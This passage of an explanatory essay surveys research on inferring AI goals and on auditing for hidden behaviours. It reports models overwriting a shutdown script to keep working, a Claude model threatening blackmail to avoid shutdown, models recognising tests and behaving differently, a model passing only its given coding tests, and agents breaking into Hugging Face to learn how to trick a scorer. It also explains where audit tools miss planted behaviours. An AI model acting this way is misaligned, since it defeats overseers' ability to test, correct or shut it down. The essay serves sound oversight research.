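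Means and ends are also hard to separate. If a mouse can get cheese only by pressing a lever, MacDermott and colleagues prove that it will score at least as high for pressing the lever as for getting the cheese. This helps an overseer who wants early warning, since an agent working towards an outcome next week must show some goal-directed behaviour tomorrow, but it is less useful for identifying the agent's ultimate goal.

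The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If these include the system's own actions, a reward like the chess player's 1 point for each move actually made can give the highest possible score to any system that always does the same thing in the same situation. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would not be very informative to measure how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes. An observer can avoid this problem by considering only the effects of the system's actions, but the score may be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the effect that matters.

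An auditor who has only logs cannot calculate the score, because the calculation requires running other policies in the same environment. The score may change in a new environment, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores in the same environment if an early choice leads them to different parts of it.

### Separating willingness from ability

A low score may mean that a system does not care about an outcome or that it is bad at achieving it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by first measuring what a model can do. Their score is

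(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. In this invented example, random choices give towers averaging 15 centimetres, the model's abilities would allow 17, and it builds towers of 16.5. It gains 1.5 centimetres over random choice out of a possible 2, so its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A less capable model that could reach only 16 centimetres, and does, gets the full score of 1.

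Everitt and colleagues estimated a model's abilities by testing it on parts of the task. In the tower task, a model could measure each block as often as it liked, but readings were typically wrong by about 10 per cent. They asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of towers built by an agent that made the same errors but always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest.

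In another task, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, they also had to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted them with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with the noisy measurements.

The team tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even though no task had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them.

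Those models are now out of date, but their ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks. It also broadly matched their willingness to rebuild a tower that kept falling down, except among the Gemini models. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its towers still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

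The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model also made little effort on the small tasks, whether from indifference or to hide what it could do, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and its score would be too high.

Everitt and colleagues measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. When told to build a tall tower, a model that measures each block only once might be strongly committed to finishing quickly, but an auditor using their measure would see only a weak commitment to building the tower.

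### The useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a fuller version of the grid experiments they began in Project Telos. They gave a text map of a grid to GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download, and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

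The team measured accuracy as the share of the model's moves that lay on a shortest route. It fell from about 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open grids to 67 per cent in mazes. A model that makes more mistakes in a maze may still be pursuing the same goal, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of what that goal is.

Rotating or reflecting the grids was more informative. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun had learned to go right, so it would have failed badly in a mirror image of its usual levels. GPT-OSS-20B's performance did not change significantly when the team rotated the grids, reflected them or swapped the start and goal. It was apparently responding to the goal's position rather than habitually moving in one direction.

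The team then added a key and a locked door. When the door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. About 3 per cent of its moves were off the shortest route, and 75 per cent of those went towards the key.

An auditor who had seen only the runs with a door could not have known whether the key was a goal in itself for the model. Removing the door means the model no longer needs the key to reach the goal square, much as Kenton and colleagues recommend for separating ends from means. The model should then have ignored the key if its only goal was to reach the square, or collected it nearly every time if it valued the key as much as the square. It collected the key in some runs, but not in nearly all of them.

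The auditor might reasonably conclude that the model was trying to reach the square and also had a weak preference for keys. This fits another test, in which two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in matching grids without a key.

But a preference for keys is only one explanation for the detours. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with making progress in games, and that its instructions did not always override this. Or it may have wrongly believed that it would need the key later. An auditor could tell the model that the key was useless. If the detours then stopped, a mistaken belief would be the likely cause. The auditor could also replace the key with a spoon. If the model went towards the spoon just as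 often, its behaviour would have little to do with keys.

The 75 per cent figure also needs to be compared with chance, because some wrong moves would approach the key anyway. If half of them would, the key's effect is much weaker than the figure suggests.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) provides a more general way to analyse mistakes by splitting a model's error into bias, a tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance, inconsistency from one attempt to the next. We would expect bias from a system that consistently pursues the wrong objective. Wrong moves that lean towards a key look more like bias, while wandering in a maze looks more like variance. In an artificial test environment, variance made up a greater share of the error in larger models, so their mistakes there would be weaker evidence of a wrong goal.

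### Measuring beliefs as well

Someone who knows a system's goal can sometimes work out its beliefs from outside. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) explains a theorem of Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt using an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden factor determines which treatment works. The experimenter varies the probability that the factor is present and notes when the agent switches treatments.

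Suppose treatment A works only when a certain factor is present and treatment B only when it is absent. An agent that wants to cure as many patients as possible switches to A once the probability that the factor is present passes 20 per cent. At that point, it must expect the same overall cure rate from either treatment. If a and b are the cure rates it expects when each treatment can work, then 0.2a = 0.8b, so it believes A is four times as effective as B. Richens and Everitt prove that enough experiments of this kind can recover the agent's whole causal model of the factors that matter to its goal, provided it always responds nearly as well as possible.

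GPT-OSS-20B made too many mistakes in mazes to infer its goals well from its actions, so Arghal and colleagues examined its internal activations instead. Levine also notes a more basic obstacle, like the one Mindermann and Armstrong found, which is that many pairs of goals and beliefs fit the same actions unless further assumptions are made.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a test of whether it is useful to attribute beliefs to a particular model. Researchers ask the model about the same uncertain fact in many different ways and try to find a single number, representing its degree of belief, that predicts all its responses. If no number does, the model's behaviour is not coherent enough for attributing beliefs to it to be useful.

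### Mice, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly by using variations of the mouse example. In the simplest variation, there is no cheese. Every route is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as a mouse wandering at random. They conclude that the definition counts any agent as directed towards anything beyond its influence.

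MacDermott and colleagues show that a system scores zero for outcomes it cannot affect, which largely answers the problem of the mouse in a grid without cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score possible here, so it does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They treat a score as the evidence that behaviour provides, and a lack of evidence does not prove that a goal is absent. The measure does miss the goal of a hungry mouse searching an empty grid, just as feedback theories missed the goal of people looking for the Holy Grail. An experimenter can solve this problem for the mouse by putting cheese in the grid.

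Replacing the mouse with a stone creates no new problem. A stone cannot move towards cheese, so it also scores zero, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede. They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method could handle the stone too, because it accounts for limited abilities. But a stone's best possible result equals the random result, so the method would divide zero by zero and give no score.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the score depends on how we formalise the situation. If all that matters is whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, the formula gives zero, because every choice has the same result. If it also matters how soon the mouse gets there, the score could be higher. The example therefore doesn't count against the formula, but it shows that the observer has to decide how to describe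 the outcome.

Their strongest objection concerns the level of detail in a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or just to stop being hungry. Experiments can distinguish some of these goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a test in which researchers move the water in a maze and see whether a rat stops going to the old place. We could similarly move the mouse's cheese, or offer it other food. But an experimenter can never test every distinction, because there is always a finer one.

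The formula can also give finer descriptions higher scores. If an observer adds more possible utility functions, the highest score can only stay the same or rise, and in the grid beside the cliff this led to a goal that was too narrow. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to objections like Rajcic and Søgaard's by saying that such a measure makes the observer's interpretation explicit and relative to a set of candidate goals. This defence is fair because two observers who agree on the candidates should get the same score. But like Powers's test, the measure does not supply the candidates, so the objection still applies to anyone who wants to discover an unknown goal.

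The objection about several agents also holds in practice. Suppose two mice move at the same time and each takes the other's choice into account. If one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues' causal diagrams do not allow two choices to depend on each other. Game theorists have methods for such cases, but the methods require assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating and what each knows, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of choices grows.

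Testing an AI agent alone may not reveal the goals it adopts in a group, which is a practical problem for auditors because agents increasingly work in groups. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which one AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and they adopted it. An auditor who had tested one of those agents alone might have found no sign of that goal.

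Agents can also drift from a goal just by reading one another's work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulated hedge fund in which recent models kept to the goal of maximising profit even under pressure to abandon it. But when researchers gave them records of weaker models that had drifted from the goal, the recent models often drifted too.

This matters for tests that score how firmly a system holds a goal. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes such a test for deciding how closely people should supervise an AI system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives a system a purpose score of 1 if it can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and 2 if it keeps the goal within a single context or for a short time. The hedge fund models might score well if a tester argued with them but badly if the tester showed them another model's work.

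### Measuring tendencies instead of goals

Some researchers measure what a system tends to do and set aside the question of its goals. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities. More ability generally helps with a task, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, a system might be offered $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 or a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is the best on average, at $15 compared with $10 and $5, but a very cautious system would take the first and a reckless one the last.

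One method gives each question an ideal band on a scale such as risk aversion, and a system is likely to answer well if it falls within that band. Its answers to questions with different bands show where it lies on the scale. Researchers prompted AI models to lean one way or the other on four scales, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and the predictions improved when the researchers took ability into account. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds more scales.

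Overseers want to know a system's goal largely to predict its behaviour, so scales that help them do this are a real advance. But researchers still have to choose the scales, and a system's position on them does not identify an outcome that it would find new ways to reach.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, come closer to testing for goals. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that policy usually forbade. In one task, a model had to finish some analyses before its machine shut down, and could cheat by tampering with the shutdown controls. Two versions of each task permitted the shortcut, but it was useful in only one. Comparing the two helps show whether a model takes the shortcut in order to finish the task, since a model that takes it even when it is useless probably has some other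 reason.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these. Emphasising that the task was critical made little difference. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that a model could finish only by breaking the rules, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 extra runs out of 210. This could fit either a model that breaks rules when it needs to finish a job or one that tries whatever is left when a command fails. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their label describes a type of action without attributing a cause.

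## How often do auditors find a goal that is hidden?

Nobody knows how often auditors overlook a hidden goal, because a goal that everyone misses is never counted. Researchers can estimate the rate by planting something in an AI model and checking whether an investigator finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 models, while earlier studies had used only a handful.

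The test models were copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta lets anyone download, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain circumstances, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

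The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Some copies learned it from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a model with their name had shown the behaviour. The copies often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. A milder version of this training used example answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and a stricter version also marked answers as wrong if they revealed it.

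The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to identify the planted behaviour. After a fixed amount of work it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

### What the investigator found

Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. It did well on behaviours that show up in everyday answers, such as a strong concern for animal welfare, which it identified in 60 of 64 runs. It identified a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs.

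| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

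In text completion, the investigator gives the model raw text to continue, with nothing to mark it as a conversation. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In prefilling, it continues an answer that the investigator has begun. These black-box methods did not help when the investigator had to write the inputs itself, but they helped a lot when a second AI model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results.

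White-box tools gave mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. With the stricter training, the success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower than with conversation alone. In one of the better cases, the investigator noticed a model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs without these tools. A tool that breaks activations into labelled features raised this to 8, and one that describes activations in words raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools with helpers reached 15.

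The 58 per cent success rate rests on a lenient test, in which one right guess out of ten counted as a success. An overseer who receives ten guesses still has to find out which of them, if any, is correct.

### Why the method of planting mattered

The investigator's success rate, averaged over all the tools, was 51.3 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. It was 22.2 per cent on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stricter training. Nine of the 12 added tools lowered the success rate on the hardest models compared with conversation alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

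Text completion with a helper was by far the most successful on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80 per cent under either kind of training against confession. These models had been trained on thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour, and asking them to continue raw text can lead them to reproduce such descriptions. The investigator could then read about the model's behaviour instead of inferring it from the model's actions.

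A goal that arises by accident in training leaves no such description. Nobody had written about a game-playing agent that runs to the right before the CoinRun agent learned to do so. The lower success rates are therefore probably a better guide to how often auditors would find such goals, although Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which of their models most resemble future systems.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance before an audit that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that checking the investigator's guesses eliminates all false alarms. If the investigator finds 58 per cent of hidden behaviours and finds none in this model, the chance falls to 0.042 / 0.942, or about 4.5 per cent. If it finds only 22.2 per cent of them, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, a drop that hardly justifies the audit.

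### From evidence to conclusion

Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests it had been given. The labelled features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

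Sheshadri and colleagues observe that, as with Powers's cursors, it is easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one.

In other runs the investigator neglected a tool or trusted it too much. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and the investigator wasted effort following them up. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even in 2025, so a stronger one would probably make both mistakes less often.

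### How far the figures carry over

Unlike an auditor of a real product, the investigator knew there was something to find. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would have reported one in a model without any. Llama also had quirks before anyone trained it further, and an investigator who correctly reported one of those would have got no credit.

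Planting a behaviour may also make it easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a tendency that developed throughout training might be spread more widely.

Most of the 14 behaviours are habits rather than goals. A model that flatters every user, for example, may not be trying to achieve anything. The behaviour closest to a goal is probably steering conversations so that users become emotionally attached. But the investigator could succeed even in that case by describing what the model does, without testing whether it would try another way if a user resisted.

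People have had mixed success in similar contests. In 2025, three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. In another contest that year, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

### When a system can recognise a test

The model that praised only Anthropic's researchers was hard to catch because its behaviour depended on who was asking. The investigator rarely noticed this through conversation alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. An auditor would have even more trouble catching a model that behaved differently when audited.

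An auditor's tests are a sample of a system's behaviour, and conclusions drawn from them apply to ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way there. Suppose one system breaks a rule in 2 per cent of cases everywhere, while another does so in 2 per cent of tests and 30 per cent of ordinary use. Their test scores would be the same, and running more tests would not distinguish them. A thousand tests would put the rate in tests at 2 per cent, give or take about a point, and a million would only make that figure more precise. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that, in general, test scores alone cannot determine the gap between behaviour in tests and in use.

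If a system can't tell tests from ordinary use, an auditor has some reason to assume that it behaves much the same in both. That assumption is getting harder to defend. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI models to pick out the tests among 746 records of conversations and computing tasks, of which 413 came from tests and the rest from ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 89 per cent of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

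These scores partly reflect the test material. Li and colleagues found that the models' judgements depended on which AI system had produced a record. All the models, including those from other companies, rated records from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like ordinary use. A model can therefore score well partly by recognising a style of writing. The wording of the questions also mattered, and questions that worked well for one model could work badly for another.

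A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested. Developers have often looked for signs of such thinking in a model's written reasoning. In tests for scheming, Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the same model could often work out what an alignment test was for.

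But a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't noticed one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5 per cent. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so an overseer who only read what the models wrote would have concluded that the newer one was less aware of tests.

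Results from activations are similar. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use the activations of any of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, with scores above 0.7.

Some experiments suggest that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, although none of the evidence above shows this. In several that Li and colleagues cite, researchers changed the activations associated with being tested, and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed too. It is harder to predict whether a model will behave better or worse. It may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it recognises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. An auditor who suspects that a model has recognised a test therefore can't just assume that it behaves worse outside the test and add a safety margin.

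### Volkswagen's two modes

Regulators have already had to deal with a product that behaved differently in tests. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported exhaust measurements from three diesel cars. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle in a Californian laboratory, where they ran in place on rollers. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) later identified those two as Volkswagens. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

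| Nitrogen oxides (g/km) | Volkswagen A | Volkswagen B | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official cycle in the laboratory | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Motorway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | not tested |
| San Francisco streets | not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Both Volkswagens easily met the limit in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, even though both started their trips with warm engines, which normally reduces emissions.

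The researchers did not conclude that anyone had cheated. They found no fault codes in the two Volkswagens, and they took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that the cars were "operating as intended". They meant that nothing was faulty, and did not know that Volkswagen had intended the cars to behave differently on the road. They suggested several ordinary explanations, such as a catalyst that was too small, or an attempt to save the fluid that one of the cars injects into its exhaust. The third car also exceeded the limit about tenfold in the hills, so a bad result on a hard route did not prove cheating.

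The road measurements showed that the laboratory results did not predict the cars' emissions in ordinary driving, but regulators had to press Volkswagen to learn why. In September 2015, the company admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings, meant to run only during official tests (DieselNet, *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*).

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, later examined the engine software itself. The software compared the distance a car had covered since starting with the distance it would have covered in various official tests. While the distance matched at least one test, the software kept the cleaner settings. Once it matched none of them, the software switched to settings for ordinary driving. The programmers had labelled this check the "acoustic condition", which suggested that it concerned engine noise.

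It is very hard to think of an innocent reason for software to compare a journey with a list of official tests. Exhaust measurements could not have shown that the software did this. A careful engineer might even have drawn the wrong conclusion from them, because a car that followed the official cycle exactly on a quiet road might have stayed in its clean mode.

Once Contag and colleagues knew what to look for, their program could analyse a version of the software in less than two minutes on average. It found a potential test detector in 406 of 924 versions. But it looked only for comparisons with test cycles, so it would not have found the arrangement they discovered by hand in a Fiat 500X. In that car, the software cleaned part of the exhaust system less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds.

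A timer like that could have an ordinary engineering purpose. The evidence against such a purpose came largely from the technical documents, which labelled one set of rules "real driving" and the other "homologation", the term for official approval. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test.

### What the company's records added

Code can show that software recognises a test, but it may not reveal why someone wanted it to. In Volkswagen's case, the company's own records revealed the reason. In the statement of facts that accompanied its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised they could not build a diesel engine that would meet the new American emissions limits and attract enough customers. In May 2006, an engineer warned colleagues by email that the acoustic function was "pure" cycle-beating and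 that they absolutely could not use it in that form. That November, a supervisor told staff to go ahead and not to get caught.

Some Volkswagen software from December 2014 checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel, which nobody does when a car is tested on rollers. According to the Department of Justice document, the engineers wanted this check to solve a mechanical problem. By 2012, parts were failing in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They wanted the software to recognise tests more reliably, and a supervisor approved the steering check in about April 2013, a year before the road measurements appeared. Without this record, the natural guess would be that the check was meant to hide the cheating better, because California was already investigating by December 2014,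 as Contag and colleagues point out.

In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which cured a stalling problem but produced too much carbon monoxide. Official tests were run with the air conditioning off, so the cars passed. General Motors paid an $11 million fine. Someone measuring only exhaust would have found much the same pattern in the Cadillacs as in the Volkswagens, with emissions higher on the road than in the test, even though the purposes were different.

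An AI model can acquire a test mode without anyone writing one into it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the course of its training. If a model learned to behave better when it thought it was being evaluated, investigators might find no list of tests in its code and no email from an engineer who had objected.

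## Can investigators establish why an AI agent did what it did?

Volkswagen's emails showed why its engineers wanted the software to recognise a test. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions on a computer, don't leave such emails, but many of them write out their reasoning as they work. In several recent cases, investigators knew fairly well what an agent had done but could not agree on its motive, meaning the goal its action served and the beliefs that made the action look useful.

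### Maths problems and a shutdown script

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave AI models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, each model received a warning that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The team counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, which some models did by overwriting the script. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable of the 13 models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

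These models may have disabled the script to stay in operation, or because a shutdown would have stopped them from finishing the problems the researchers had told them to solve. An agent with either goal would have disabled the script, so repeating the experiment could not show which goal the models had.

Palisade's team then told the models to allow a shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced its resistance to 67 per cent. Resistance fell to 2 per cent only when the team told it that the instruction took priority over literally everything else.

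Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, started from what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in a similar set-up. When it failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress, and sometimes also that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The researchers then changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted only immediate compliance as success, so a model failed if it first looked at a file or tried to submit its answers early, even if it sabotaged nothing.

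| What the researchers did | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Gave no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told it to comply if a shutdown message came | 84% |
| Told it that complying took priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| Added that the shutdown would wipe it and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Gave no advance warning, but asked for the shutdown after the task | 100% |

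The last row is the most informative. Once the task was over, a shutdown would affect only the model's continued operation, so a model that had continued operation as a goal in itself should still have resisted. This change works like removing the locked door from GPT-OSS-20B's grid, which made the key useless.

The rise from 84 to 100 per cent is harder to interpret because the researchers made two changes at once. Gemini had sometimes stopped running commands, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown, which counted as a failure under the strict count. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining to Gemini how to comply.

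With DeepMind's clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini did not resist shutdown in any of 500 runs each. At 95 per cent confidence, that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. Palisade's own clearer wording had not stopped every model from resisting, and it worked less well than DeepMind's when the DeepMind team tried it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the wording had such a large effect that the set-up could reveal little about any wish to survive. The models might still have a weak preference for survival that is outweighed by a stronger one for following instructions.

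Some critics replied that this does not remove the danger. A model with almost any task has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can't finish the task afterwards, and AI safety researchers had long predicted that models would resist shutdown for this reason. The DeepMind team answered that the distinction matters because better instructions can correct a goal that comes from the user's instructions, but not one that stays with the model from one conversation to the next. The critics have a point about the risk, but in making it they accept the re-analysis's account of the motive, which was to finish the task.

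Thorstad gives further reasons not to conclude from Palisade's results that future systems would resist a shutdown needed to prevent a catastrophe. The experiment used only one task, in which continuing did no significant harm, and once the instructions were clear, most of the resistance came from one model.

A later University of California study, in which AI models acted to preserve other models, raised a similar problem (Fortune, 2026). The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human protectiveness from their training data, might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might even have something like solidarity with other AIs. An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by threatening a person instead of a model, since a general aversion to harm should extend to the person and solidarity among AIs should not.

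### Lessons from ape language

People easily over-attribute motives, even to cardboard triangles. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers risk doing this when they test AI models for scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend). They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

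A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Observers treated such moments as significant without asking how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting his signs. In one of his most famous "sentences", Nim used 16 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange. He may have learned only that signing a lot brought the orange sooner.

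Summerfield and colleagues criticise many scheming studies for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in words that assume an intention. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived them into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad.

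One interpretation of the shutdown experiments is that the models received conflicting instructions with a frightening story attached. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another was better, might waver between them in much the same way, and nobody would call this a threat to humanity. The DeepMind results fit this interpretation well.

In another experiment, a Claude model read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues object that the story put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways for it to meet its goal. They compare such a model to an actor playing a gangster, whose conduct on stage doesn't predict how he behaves elsewhere.

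There are several replies to these criticisms. Researchers can't always foresee how the public will retell their results. A contrived test can still prove that a behaviour is possible, which was the stated aim of at least one study that Summerfield and colleagues criticise. The complaint about anecdotes doesn't fit Palisade's work well, since it reported rates for 13 models. The comparison with an actor is less reassuring when an agent has real tools, because an agent playing a hacker could break into a real computer.

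Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take seriously the risk that AI systems might scheme. The most useful part of their criticism is the demand for control conditions. Without the runs in which the shutdown came after the task, the DeepMind team would have had much less reason to prefer one motive over the other.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. No researcher had written a scenario to encourage the attack. The motive seemed obvious at first. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test.

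Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including written reasoning, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.

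The investigators had an AI model sort the apparent reasons why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour. One agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
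| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents apparently joined because of an assignment, so Levine's description of one agent giving the goal to hundreds of others seems too simple.

The AI model labelled the scorer as the main interest of about 60 of the 100 agents, and solutions or other agents' records as the main interest of about 30. The investigators warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they had no time to check the labels in detail. One interest was present in 97 agents and the other in 89, so at least 86 must have shown both. The finding therefore depends on which interest mattered more to each agent, which is harder to judge than whether an interest was present.

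### Would the actions have been enough?

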